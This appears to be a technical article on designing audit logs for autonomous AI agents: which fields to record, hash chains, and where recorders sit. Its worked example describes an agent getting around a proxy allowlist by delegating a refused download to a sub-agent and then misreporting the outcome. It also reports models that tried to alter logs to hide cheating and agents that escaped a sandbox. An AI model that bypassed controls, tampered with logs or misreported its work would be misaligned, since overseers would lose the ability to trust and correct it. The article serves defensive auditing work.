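# Audit logging for autonomous AI agents: what to record, how to make tampering detectable, and how to tell policy denials from runtime errors

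## What an agent audit log is and what it has to withstand

An audit log is a record of who did what in a computer system, on whose authority and with what outcome, kept so that someone can later check what happened. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and taking them through other programs, with little or no human approval for each step. A run can last days and include thousands of actions, most of which nobody watches. If something goes wrong, the log may be the only way to find out what the agent did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states the principle that an agent's decisions and actions must remain "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised ...", both during a run and after it.

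### From a proposal to a result

A language model only produces text. Everything else an agent does goes through the harness, the code around the model.

Suppose the model needs a file from the internet. The harness builds a prompt from the user's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the history of the run so far, and sends it to the model. The reply contains a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, in this case a command that downloads the file. The command has not run yet. The harness parses the request, may check it against its own rules or ask a person for approval, and starts the command inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks the agent's code can reach. In a well-confined setup, the only way out of the sandbox is through a network proxy, which checks the requested host against an allowlist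 (the hosts that this agent may contact) and forwards or refuses the request. The proxy is therefore the enforcement point, the component that allows or blocks the action. For a write to disk, the enforcement point would usually be the operating system's kernel. The harness then formats the output or error message and adds it to the next prompt, and the model picks its next step.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) also includes in the harness the code that condenses old history when the prompt gets too long, the code that reads and writes memory between runs, and the code that delegates work to a sub-agent with its own prompt. Several of these components could write an audit record, which is a structured entry about one action. Their records of the same download would differ because the proxy handles a host name but never the user's request, while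 the harness handles the request and the returned text but not what the command did in between.

### An invented run

The following run is invented. It involves nothing exotic.

1. A user asks a coding agent to repair a build, the process that turns source code into a working program.
2. The agent reads the repository where the code is stored.
3. It runs the tests, which fail.
4. It requests a package from a host that is not on the allowlist, and the network proxy refuses.
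5. It tries a mirror, a server with copies of the same packages, which the allowlist permits. The mirror is down.
6. It tries to write a file outside its workspace, the directory assigned to it, and the sandbox blocks the write.
7. It delegates the download to a sub-agent whose proxy rule is looser. The sub-agent fetches the package from the host in step 4, and the download succeeds.
8. It reports to the user: "network trouble, resolved".

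The user gets a repaired build and a mildly reassuring message. The message is partly true, since the mirror really was down. But a rule caused the refusal in step 4, step 6 had nothing to do with the network, and the trouble was "resolved" when a second agent fetched what the proxy had refused to the first. Step 7 matters most, but on its own it looks the most harmless, because a sub-agent made a request that its rule permitted and the request worked. It is recognizable as a way around the allowlist only when read alongside step 4. A model that isn't scheming, and just keeps trying things until the build passes, would leave the same eight steps behind.

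*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) rates a tool call that succeeds while breaking a policy as more dangerous than one that fails loudly, because the agent gets no signal to correct itself and the transcript can look like a success. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a correct end state that an agent reached through procedural violations, and puts it at about 27% of successes for GPT-5 and 76% to 78% for a Mistral model on retail and airline tasks. Those rates are high partly because the measure also counts lapses such as departing from the user's intent. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found far fewer violations on another airline benchmark, with 1 in 152 successful runs in one set and 10 in 189 in another. On AgentDojo, a different test suite for agents, it found 71 in 570. It attributes the low airline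 figures to the benchmark comparing the final database with the expected one, so that a forbidden change often fails the task as well. A software build has no such protection, because it passes regardless of where the package came from.

### Traces and audit logs

Most teams that run agents already log a lot of data. Tracing tools such as LangSmith and Langfuse store prompts, tool calls and timings so that developers can work out why a run failed. The people who use these debugging traces share the interests of whoever keeps them. A team can keep one run in a hundred to save money, cut long outputs or delete last month's data, and the traces are still useful for debugging. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) states the assumption behind these tools, which is that the logs can be changed and that one party both produces and reads them.

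An audit log may be read by people who don't trust its keeper, such as a customer whose data leaked, a regulator, or another company whose agent handed over the task. These readers must be able to reach a conclusion without taking the keeper's word for it. Sampling and deletion are convenient in tracing but cause problems in an audit log. A sampled log may lack the one run in dispute, and a reader can't tell a deletion made for privacy from one made to hide something.

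*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls a system auditable when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to determine whether it followed policy and who was responsible. In one of the paper's examples, which is close to the build run, an agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, that the agent retried with modified content, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those entries, an auditor can't tell a clean run from one in which the agent worked its way around the policy. Existing logs have similar gaps. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment that replayed stored agent runs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps.

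An audit log doesn't need a special file format. Shah and Kathrotia note that existing tracing software can carry their audit records, and one stream of events could feed both a trace and an audit log. The two differ in what the person keeping the records can later change without anyone noticing.

### Who might falsify or lose the record

The most obvious threat to the log is the agent itself. Its message in step 8 is its own account of the run, and a model can misreport what it read or why it acted. For that reason Shah and Kathrotia have harness code write the records, into a store that the agent cannot modify. An agent with write access to the log file could delete it, perhaps while freeing up disk space. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity centre of the US standards institute NIST has called for logging that resists tampering by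 the agent systems themselves. Shah and Kathrotia list two problems that remain open even with a separate store. An attacker can steer the agent onto a channel that nobody logs, or flood the harness with events.

An intruder who takes over the agent's machine can do all of this on purpose. In the 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey described the limits of any defence in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. No method can protect entries written after the takeover, because the attacker controls what the machine writes. Cryptography can make changes to earlier entries detectable, but preventing their deletion takes hardware that cannot erase, such as write-once disks or paper printouts. Detection also requires the machine to eventually communicate with one that the attacker doesn't control. The intruder in Bindschaedler and colleagues' threat model can edit, delete and reorder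 entries, and can also show different readers different versions of the log, each consistent in itself.

The log also has to withstand tampering by the operator, the company that runs the agent and usually the log as well. Schneier and Kelsey already considered a person in charge of the machine who intends to "rewrite history". Operators are harder to guard against than intruders because they may hold the signing keys and have plenty of time. An operator with the keys could regenerate the whole log with valid signatures a week after the incident, unless an outsider already held a copy or a fingerprint of the original. Some designs leave this case out, and Shah and Kathrotia's does so explicitly. Such a design is reasonable for a company that investigates its own agents, but a poor choice for anyone in a dispute with that company.

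Many records probably go missing by accident, for example because a process crashes before it writes its last entries or a disk fills up. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts the usual question in the literature, how to make a log immutable, with whether the log stays complete under real load. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010), an internet standard for signing ordinary system logs, warns that the mechanism becomes useless if messages arrive cut short. It also gives each signer a counter that rises at every reboot, so that a reader can tell the messages before a restart from those after it. Attackers can also disguise deletion as an accident, so Schneier and Kelsey have the machine record even an aborted start of the log. Otherwise, an attacker could wipe the file and blame a communications failure at start-up.

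### Five properties

To stand up to all of this a log needs five properties, and it can easily have some of them without the others.

Integrity means that nobody has changed or removed an entry since the recorder (the component that writes the records) wrote it, or that a reader can detect any change or removal. Order means that a reader can establish the sequence of events. If the log placed the sub-agent's download before the proxy's refusal, the workaround would look like a coincidence. Completeness means that every action in scope has an entry. Attribution ties each entry to the agent that acted and to the person or agent on whose authority it acted. Without it, step 7 would look like an unrelated download by some sub-agent. Availability means that authorised people can still obtain and read the records when they need them, which may be a year later. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe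 a case where only availability fails. A fingerprint on a public ledger proves that the log existed, but the stored contents are permanently lost.

Engineers separated most of these properties long before AI agents existed. Kelsey and colleagues list origin authentication, message integrity, replay resistance, sequencing and detection of missing messages as separate properties that their standard adds to a system log. Nian and colleagues use five "dimensions" that only partly overlap with these. One is policy checkability, which is whether the record contains the fields an auditor needs to decide if an action broke a rule. That depends on what the recorder writes down, so a log can be perfectly preserved and still lack a field the auditor needs.

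### Why an intact log can be incomplete

Hash chains are the usual tool for protecting a log's integrity and order. Each record contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it, so a later change breaks the chain. A log can pass verification and still be incomplete, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) shows with a constructed case. A firm's agent sends documents by email, and its signed, hash-chained log passes verification. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Verification can't distinguish between these explanations because it only covers the entries that exist.

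To see why, suppose the claim is that every email had a valid approval. In one case, the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both with approval. In another, it also sent *c* without approval and left *c* out of the log. The two logs are identical, including their signatures, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Adding more cryptography to the same entries doesn't change this. A single proven violation is enough to refute the claim, whatever else is missing, but supporting it requires evidence that would have exposed any violation.

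Numbering the entries exposes a missing message only if the signer counted it before it was lost. An action that never reached the recorder gets no number, so it leaves no gap.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a working harness, the coding tool aider. The researchers added a hash chain to aider's own record, then made aider falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but a ledger that the researchers' sandbox kept outside the harness exposed the falsification every time.

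Records also lose content without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with one model, for this reason or a similar one. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with the outside ledger and found that 33 would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. A reader cannot tell from a record alone whether it is one of the 33, and none of the sixteen agent frameworks in their audit keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

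Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder detected every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests, but they explicitly list completeness as a non-goal. Testing for completeness requires comparing the log with a second record, made by a component that the action has to pass through. If the harness's log in the build run lacked step 7, the chain would still verify and the numbers would show no gap. The only sign of the download would be a line in the proxy's log, under the looser rule. If the sub-agent had also bypassed the proxy, neither log would contain the download.

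## Choosing what each record contains

The designer of an audit log has to guess what an investigator will want to know about actions that haven't happened yet. For ordinary computer systems, a common standard is control AU-3 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. It requires each audit record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people, programs or objects associated with it.

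A single line could satisfy AU-3 for step 4 of the build run by recording that at 09:14 a program in the build sandbox requested a package from an outside host and the proxy denied the request. From that line alone, an investigator couldn't tell who wanted the build repaired, which rule the proxy applied, whether a person could have approved an exception, or where the agent got the host's name. AU-3 works best when the person who decides on an action also carries it out. An agent run splits these roles among the user, the model, the harness and the proxy, so a record needs more than one "who" and one "what".

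There is no agreed format for the rest. A draft architecture for agent auditing at the IETF, which develops many internet standards, states that auditability requires linking intent, delegation, authorization and execution. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a proposal for an IETF working group on the subject, lists a data model for records among its requirements.

### Which question each field answers

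To show who acted, each record needs one field for the agent and another for the responsible person, either the user who set the task or the employee who answers for the agent. If the main agent and its sub-agent share a service account and the log contains only the account name, steps 4 and 7 look like one program that was refused permission and later got it for no visible reason. Shah and Kathrotia also distinguish the model from the harness as possible actors. This helps when a download fails and the harness retries by itself, because the model didn't choose the second attempt.

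An investigator can use the model and harness versions to find other runs that might have the same problem. The harness version is needed because the harness affects how the model works. Shah and Kathrotia cite a comparison of coding harnesses running the same model, in which some processed up to 40 times as much text per solved task as others. A session identifier groups the records of one run, so somebody who finds step 7 can look up what came before it.

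The proposed action and the executed action need separate fields because they can differ. A harness may rewrite a file path, or a person may edit a command before approving it. In step 6, the agent proposed a write that did not take place.

For the policy decision, the record needs the verdict, the component that reached it, the rule, and the rule's version. The version is needed because allowlists change. If someone adds the host from step 4 the next morning, an investigator who checks the current list will conclude that the proxy malfunctioned. Allowed actions need the rule and its version too. The "allow" in step 7 cites a different rule from the "deny" in step 4, for the same host.

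An approval field should show whether a person agreed and exactly what they agreed to. Bindschaedler and colleagues record the approver's identity, the time and the prompt that the approver saw, and they recommend a cryptographic signature that ties the approval to the specific action. The prompt matters because someone who clicked yes to "install missing dependency?" did not approve a particular host. Shah and Kathrotia add a count of how many times the agent has used the approval, because an agent that retries, or resumes after a crash, can otherwise carry out an action several times on a single approval.

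The effect field is for observable changes, such as a return value, a new file or an error. The agent's interpretation, such as "network trouble, resolved", belongs in the record of its message to the user.

The sources of the input help explain why the agent tried this host. The host name may have come from the test output, or from an installation guide that an outsider had edited to point to a malicious package. The harness can list every piece of content in the prompt, along with the tool call that brought it in, but it can't determine which piece the model acted on. For a sub-agent, a delegation field identifies the agent that handed over the task and the authority that came with it. Each record also needs a timestamp from the recorder's clock and a field showing whether the recorder wrote it before or after the action.

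### A record for step 4

With these fields, the record of the refused download could look like this. The names and values are invented, and a real list of input sources would be longer.

```json
{
  "record_id": "run-7731/0019",
  "session": "run-7731",
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:07.412Z",
  "written": "after_action",
  "recorder": "harness",
  "actor": "build-agent",
  "responsible_person": "user-318",
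  "model": "example-model-2026-09",
  "harness": "example-harness 4.2.1",
  "input_sources": [
    {"content": "test output", "from_record": "run-7731/0017"},
    {"content": "docs/INSTALL.md", "from_record": "run-7731/0006"}
  ],
  "proposed_action": {
    "tool": "shell",
    "arguments": "curl -O https://packages.example.org/libparse-2.3.tar.gz"
  },
  "policy_decision": {
    "enforcement_point": "network-proxy",
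    "verdict": "deny",
    "rule": "build-agent-allowed-hosts",
    "rule_version": 37,
    "reason": "host not on allowlist"
  },
  "approval": "not requested",
  "executed_action": {
    "command": "as proposed",
    "network_request": "not forwarded"
  },
  "effect": {
    "outcome": "denied",
    "exit_code": 56,
    "files_changed": []
  },
  "delegated_by": null,
  "previous_record_hash": "9c41..."
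}
```

The download command did run inside the sandbox. It requested a connection from the proxy and failed with exit code 56, which curl also uses when a connection breaks. Without the policy decision in the record, the refusal in step 4 would be hard to tell from a network fault like the one in step 5. The approval field contains "not requested" because an empty field could also mean that somebody approved the action and the recorder missed the approval.

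The record for step 7 would contain the same host with a different actor, a different rule, the verdict "allow" and a pointer to the delegation. It still couldn't show who decided that sub-agents should have a looser rule, so that decision needs its own entry. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) puts approvals, waivers (exceptions with a limited time or scope) and attestations into the same log as technical changes, and each entry gives the decision's owner, reason and scope. The paper's common schema has identifiers for models, datasets and deployments but no dedicated field for a tool call, so it would be of little use for step 4. It is better suited to recording who loosened the sub-agent's rule and whether the exception had an end date.

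### What stored runs leave out

The agent runs that researchers publish contain far less than this. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran the replay experiment behind Shah and Kathrotia's remark about missing approvals and timestamps. They converted each stored run from three safety benchmarks into a list of events and fed the lists to MonPoly, a program that checks sequences of events against rules about what must have happened earlier.

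Kekatos and colleagues' five general rules all required an earlier approval for a risky action, such as deleting, paying or sending something out. Explicit approvals appeared in none of the 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, in 6 of 483 from STAC (a collection of attacks that chain together harmless-looking steps), and in 2 of 571 records from R-Judge. With almost no approvals in the data, the rules simply flagged anything risky. They fired on 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and on 29.3% of the 123 runs with no attack. Kekatos and colleagues admit that a keyword search would have done the same. The three datasets also lacked real timestamps, so they had to write their own logs to test time limits, such as consent no more than 24 hours old.

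These are research test sets, so the counts are weak evidence of what companies log in production. Careless logging also doesn't fully explain the missing approvals, because AgentDojo gives the agent one user message and then lets it work alone, so nobody can approve anything. An approval field will stay empty in a system that never asks anyone for approval. For comparison, the researchers searched 1,980 runs of τ-bench, a benchmark with airline and retail tasks in which the agent must ask the user before it changes anything. In 52.5% of those runs, the user's messages contained permission before the change. τ-bench has no approval tool either, and the search identified these approvals by their wording.

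Kekatos and colleagues also measured the effect of adding a single field. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule that flagged payments in general caught 79.2% of successful attacks and fired on 44.0% of harmless runs. When the rule used the payee's identity to flag only payees that hadn't appeared in earlier account data, it caught 70.0% of successful attacks and fired on 24.0% of harmless runs. The 24% is a rough estimate because there were only 25 harmless runs, but runs from other models showed the same drop in false alarms.

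They then attacked the new field by planting one line formatted like account data, which made the attacker's account count as a known payee in 94% of the runs that the rule had flagged. Accepting a payee only from the result of a lookup that the agent had actually made reduced the 94% to zero and detected just as many attacks. The weak and fixed versions gave identical results on runs without a planted line, so a test without an attacker would not have revealed the difference. In an audit record, the recorder therefore has to fill in the source field from the tool call that produced the content, because an attacker can write any label that appears inside the content.

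The twelve fields that Kekatos and colleagues propose for future benchmarks include the state before and after each action, but not the policy decision. Leaving it out makes sense for a checker that evaluates the rules itself, but an investigator also needs to know what the proxy decided at the time.

### Three designs compared

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record format with 12 mandatory and 15 optional fields. It is one person's IETF draft (revision 01, August 2026), and the IETF has not endorsed it. Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder has eight fields that follow an action from intent to delegation. Shah and Kathrotia's approach is to write a record whenever the harness moves information from one place to another. This includes tool calls, content entering the prompt, the condensing of old history (compaction), writes to memory and rollbacks.

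| Field | Sharif | Bindschaedler and colleagues | Shah and Kathrotia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | Only if someone overrides the agent or receives an escalation | Only as approver | Yes |
| Model version | Optional | Not listed | Not listed |
| Software version | Agent version | Hashes of the agent program, tool wrappers and skills | Hashes of rule files and tool schemas |
| Action | Tool name, hash of the arguments | Proposed and executed action in separate fields | Tool and arguments |
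| Policy decision | Outcome; optional rule identifier and reason codes | Guardrail, verdict and policy version | Checks and their results |
| Approval | No dedicated field | Approver, prompt and time | Approval identifier and number of uses |
| Input sources | Optional hash of the input | Documents and tool outputs, with hashes; environment | Identifiers, hashes and trust labels |
| Delegation | Receiving agent, hash of the task | Requesting agent, parent event, scope of authority | Task, permissions and returned result |
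| Compaction, memory, rollback | No | No | Yes |

None of the three requires the model version, which is a strange omission for logs of AI agents. Sharif's mandatory fields cover most of AU-3 but don't include a location. His format would handle step 4 poorly, because the record would contain the outcome "denied", the tool name "shell" and a hash of the command, so a reader couldn't see the host. The closest of his nine standard reason codes is for a capability that the agent doesn't hold. An implementer can define a better code, but another company's software may not recognize it. The Flight Recorder would capture step 4 well, but not the user who asked for the repair.

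Shah and Kathrotia's extra records can help because an agent can go wrong between tool calls. They cite a test in which compaction, or condensing the history, kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average. Suppose the user in the build run had begun with "use only our approved hosts", and the harness compacted the history between steps 4 and 7. The tool calls would be the same whether the harness dropped the instruction from the summary or the model ignored it, but a compaction record would distinguish the two because it lists which constraints survived.

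Merging stored memories can cause similar losses. In another test they cite, a claim survived the merge without the restrictions on its use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. A rollback can also be incomplete, because the harness restores the files but the server that runs the model may still hold abandoned turns in its cache. In one study, that leftover state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Shah and Kathrotia's rollback record therefore links the restored files to the server's cache, or contains a flag if the model provider hides the cache.

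They tested their records on 240 multi-step runs, half of them with planted faults. With the full records, their checks caught 98.3% of the faulty runs without a false alarm. With a log of tool calls alone, they caught 16.7%. Part of this gap comes from their choice of faults, since most of the six kinds they planted occur at transfers that a tool log omits. Their comparison of individual fields is more useful. The full records let them find the exact step that caused the fault in 98.3% of cases. This fell to 48.3% without the fields that trace content back to its source, to 65.0% without the approval and cache fields, and to 83.3% without the details of what compaction changed.

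These records add little overhead, at about 524 bytes each and under a tenth of a millisecond in the typical case, but checking whether a summary preserved a constraint takes an extra model call. A team that can't build everything at once should start with actions and approvals, as Shah and Kathrotia also suggest.

### Searching the records

Separate fields should also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on synthetic workloads, in which a program generates a long series of tool calls. They planted a prompt injection in one workload. This was an instruction, hidden in a document that the agent retrieves, that led to a destructive command. They then asked five questions about the incident, including which guardrail had evaluated the command and whether one agent had delegated it to another. They answered each question both by keyword search in a plain log and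 by looking up fields in the structured records.

The keyword search for guardrail evaluations returned 79 entries, one of them relevant, for a precision (the share of results that are relevant) of 0.013. The search for delegations returned all 13 delegation events, one of them relevant, for a precision of 0.077. The field lookups had a precision of 1.0 on both questions and missed no relevant entries.

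The guardrail comparison overstates the advantage of structured records, because the field lookup searched for one rule by name while the keyword search used general terms such as "guardrail". Anyone who got 79 results would refine the search. The delegation result is more convincing, because the field lookup followed a pointer from the destructive command back to the event that caused it, which a keyword search cannot do.

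Both results come from a single run, on questions that Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote about failures they had planted. They compared against plain logging rather than an established audit product, and they warn that part of the improvement comes from the search tool. They also replayed five real coding runs, but only to measure speed and storage, and those runs contained no approvals or delegations to search for. The test makes it plausible that structured fields save an investigator time, but how much time they save in a real incident is unknown.

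### Full content, encrypted content or hashes

A field can contain the content itself, an encrypted copy, or only a hash, the same kind of fingerprint that links records in a hash chain.

Records that keep the full content are the easiest to investigate. An investigator can read which host the agent contacted in step 4, whereas a hash would only let them confirm a guess. Shah and Kathrotia want the full text of tool arguments, transcripts and dropped constraints to remain available for review, in a store with restricted access.

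An agent's inputs and outputs can include customer data, private source code and passwords typed into commands. Logging all of it copies a company's most sensitive data into a record that nobody is supposed to alter. Ojewale and colleagues prefer metadata to raw text for this reason, and they warn against using logs as a pretext for surveillance of workers or users.

Sharif goes furthest in the other direction and forbids raw inputs and outputs in the record. Anyone who needs them for debugging must keep them in a separate system. In his own example, a payment agent transfers 500 pounds, and the records contain the amount, the result of a sanctions check and the policy that approved the payment, but the recipient appears only inside a hash. If a customer later complained that the money went to the wrong account, investigators would need the separate system to settle the complaint.

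Hashing also fails to protect short or predictable values. Nobody can compute a long, unpredictable text from its hash, but someone with a list of a company's account numbers can hash each one and look for a match. For identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which prevent this as long as the key stays secret.

Bindschaedler and colleagues put hashes and basic metadata in the log and store the encrypted content outside it. Each event has its own key, so an operator can open three events out of a thousand for an auditor without exposing the rest. But the software derives these keys from one key for the whole batch, so anyone who obtains the batch key, for example through a court order, can read every event in the batch. The scheme also depends on the operator's cooperation. An operator who is a party to a dispute can refuse to hand over the keys or claim to have lost them.

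Record size matters mainly for agents that work through a graphical screen. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand records of hashes and pointers take up half a megabyte, while the screenshots from a comparable run take up hundreds of megabytes or gigabytes. A hash can't replace those screenshots, because nobody can capture the screen again once it has changed.

The best default is probably to encrypt arguments and outputs but leave the tool, host, rule and verdict readable, because people will search for them. A hash alone is enough when a reliable copy of the content exists elsewhere, such as a file in a repository that keeps every version.

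### Whether to record the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they choose an action. Before step 7, that text might have been "the proxy blocks this host for me, but the sub-agent's rule is looser" or "download failed, try delegating". The eight steps are the same either way, so an investigator would want to see the text. *NHE Reasoning-Audit Log* (Ruvalcaba, 2026), another individual draft at the IETF, gives each reasoning step its own entry in the hash chain, next to the tool calls. The entry includes the model and its provider, but storing the reasoning text is optional.

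Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out, so their intent field contains only the proposed tool and its arguments. They argue that reasoning varies between providers and model versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid logging it. Shah and Kathrotia warn that a model may misreport why it acted. This is another reason for caution, since an investigator could mistake a plausible explanation for the actual cause.

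Sharif's draft has an optional field for a hash of the reasoning. The hash can show whether a transcript the operator produces later matches the original, so it is useful only if somebody also keeps the text.

The variation between models is a weak objection, because an audit log only has to record what this model wrote on this occasion. Privacy and contracts are more serious objections, and a contract can settle the question for a company that rents its model. The risk of misreporting is a reason to read the text sceptically but still keep it, as investigators do with witness statements they don't believe.

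Where the contract allows it, the operator should store the reasoning in encrypted form and label it as model output. The other fields should be complete enough to reconstruct the run without it. If the reasoning mentioned the sub-agent's looser rule, that would be strong evidence that the workaround in step 7 was deliberate, but if it mentioned only a failed download, the workaround could still have been deliberate.

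## Choosing which component writes the record, and when

The example record for step 4 names the harness as its recorder, although the proxy refused the download. The harness could fill in the rule and its version only if the proxy passed them on, because any recorder can write down only what reaches it. Whoever controls the recorder can also usually stop it from recording. The four practical places for a recorder are the agent itself, the harness, a gateway or proxy, and the operating system underneath the sandbox.

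### The agent itself

An agent could keep its own log by adding a line to a file after each action. This takes almost no engineering, and the agent can state its purpose, which other components have to infer. However, the agent learns the result of an action only from the text that the harness returns, and it may forget an entry or get one wrong. The agent in the build run summed up its work as "network trouble, resolved", and its own log would probably have been no better.

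A model may also try to falsify a log. In August 2026, OpenAI published the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, about agents that broke out of an internal test environment in July. OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, and it found little evidence that models tried to fool human reviewers.

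This is a good reason not to let an agent keep the only log, even if no outsider is attacking it. It is weaker evidence that separate recording works. OpenAI can only report the attempts it noticed, and it may have missed successful ones. The models wrote openly about these deceptions in their reasoning, which presumably made the attempts easier to find. OpenAI is also describing its own systems, doesn't say how many attempts there were, and had no comparison group of agents that kept their own logs.

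Sharif's draft allows an agent to write its own records at the two lowest of five trust levels, and calls for the operator to declare this. At the higher levels, a component independent of the agent "should" write the records, preferably signing them with its own key. The levels measure how thoroughly someone has verified the agent's identity, which has little to do with how much harm the agent could do, so an unverified agent with access to a production database could write its own log and still conform to the draft.

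Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything. That is true of a gateway run by a third party, but an operator who runs the gateway and would be embarrassed by the log does have an incentive. Sharif partly addresses this in his implementation notes by recommending two copies, one in an ordinary database that the operator can search and an append-only one controlled by a compliance team or outside auditor. Somebody then compares the two every hour or day.

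### The harness

The harness can record the user's request, approvals, delegations and the exact text that the model received.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes two drawbacks of logging at this level. Developers have to keep updating the logging code as agent frameworks change, and a single shell command can start programs that the harness doesn't follow. Suppose the command in step 6 was `make install`, and it ran a script that started a program to copy files. The harness would record the command, its exit code and any text it printed, but not which files the child processes opened.

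If the agent's commands run under the same user account as the harness, they may be able to edit the harness's log or stop the harness. Shah and Kathrotia prevent the editing by using a separate store, but they assume that the harness itself is sound. Its developer or operator can make it record something false, as Dai and colleagues did with aider.

### A gateway or proxy

A gateway sits between the agent and a resource the agent is trying to use. It can be a network proxy, like the one in the build run, or a tool gateway, which receives each tool call before it runs. Because a gateway is also an enforcement point, it can record its own decision, whereas a harness can record only the information it received about that decision. Nian and colleagues similarly describe enforcement as a source of evidence as well as protection.

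One example is Aegis, a tool gateway that works with 14 agent frameworks. It allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 23.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, which is negligible when a model takes seconds to reply. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Aegis records the immediate caller and the session but not the full chain of delegation, so its records for step 7 would show the sub-agent's download but might not show that the main agent had asked for it.

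A gateway's log is complete only if the agent can't bypass the gateway. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, built a broker that handles all of a coding agent's access to files, programs and the network. The agent runs in a kernel sandbox and can't read even its own workspace without going through the broker, so every read leaves a record. Commey ran 74 scripted attacks, including 10 in which the agent's process tried to go around the broker. All 10 failed with the sandbox in place. When it was removed, all 10 succeeded, and the agent's process could then cut short the audit log.

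The broker is fast, taking a median of 4.0 milliseconds for a request that does nothing, plus 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds to start a program. Compatibility is a bigger problem, since the agent could complete 43 of 46 single operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. A company that wants a log its agents cannot bypass may have to give up some of what those agents can do.

### The kernel or host

Programs rely on the operating system's kernel to open files, start other programs and make network connections. Linux's built-in audit system can log these requests. The newer eBPF lets administrators run small, automatically checked programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs. Either can record what child processes do without relying on the harness.

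A kernel recorder doesn't capture the user's request or a person's approval, and it captures little about actions on other systems. If an agent deletes a customer's account through a web service, the local kernel handles only an encrypted connection.

Anyone with administrator rights on the machine can usually switch the recorder off. OpenAI's agents gained such rights on the virtual machine that hosted a test sandbox, and later on another machine in the research environment. The company doesn't report that the agents disabled a recorder, and it is adding more sensors of this kind. Sending each record to another machine immediately would at least preserve the records made before a takeover.

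### Steps 4 to 7 in three logs

The following table shows what three recorders could capture from the middle of the build run, assuming that the harness runs both agents.

| Step | Harness | Network proxy | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Refused download | The user's request, the `curl` command, its error | The host, "deny", the rule | `curl` started and connected to the proxy |
| 5. Mirror down | The new command, its error | The mirror's host, "allow", no answer from the mirror | `curl` started and connected to the proxy |
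| 6. Blocked write | `make install`, its exit code and output | Nothing | The program that tried to write, the file path, the refusal |
| 7. Delegated download | The task given to the sub-agent, its commands and reply | The host from step 4, "allow", the looser rule | `curl` started, connected to the proxy and saved a file |

Steps 4, 5 and 7 begin the same way in the kernel's log, with a connection to the proxy's address. An investigator might recover the host from the arguments to `curl`, but the kernel's log contains neither the reason for the download nor the rule that allowed or refused it. The harness's log contains the reason, but for step 6 it may record only a failed `make install`. The proxy's log has the strongest evidence of the workaround, two requests to the same host with different verdicts, but it doesn't show that the requests belonged to the same task.

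### Joining kernel events to the model's text

AgentSight tries to link the purpose of an agent's actions to their effects. It uses eBPF to read the messages between the harness and the model at the encryption library, where they are still plain text, and to record which programs start, which files they open and where they connect. It then matches the two streams using three clues. The program should descend from the agent's process, the event should follow a model reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and the reply may contain the same file name, web address or command. A second language model checks the combined trace for suspicious behaviour.

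In one test, a project's instructions led a coding agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the attack. AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by an average of 2.9%, but each task was run only three times. Zheng and colleagues claim that the clues "definitively establish causal relationships", which is too strong for a method they also describe as heuristic.

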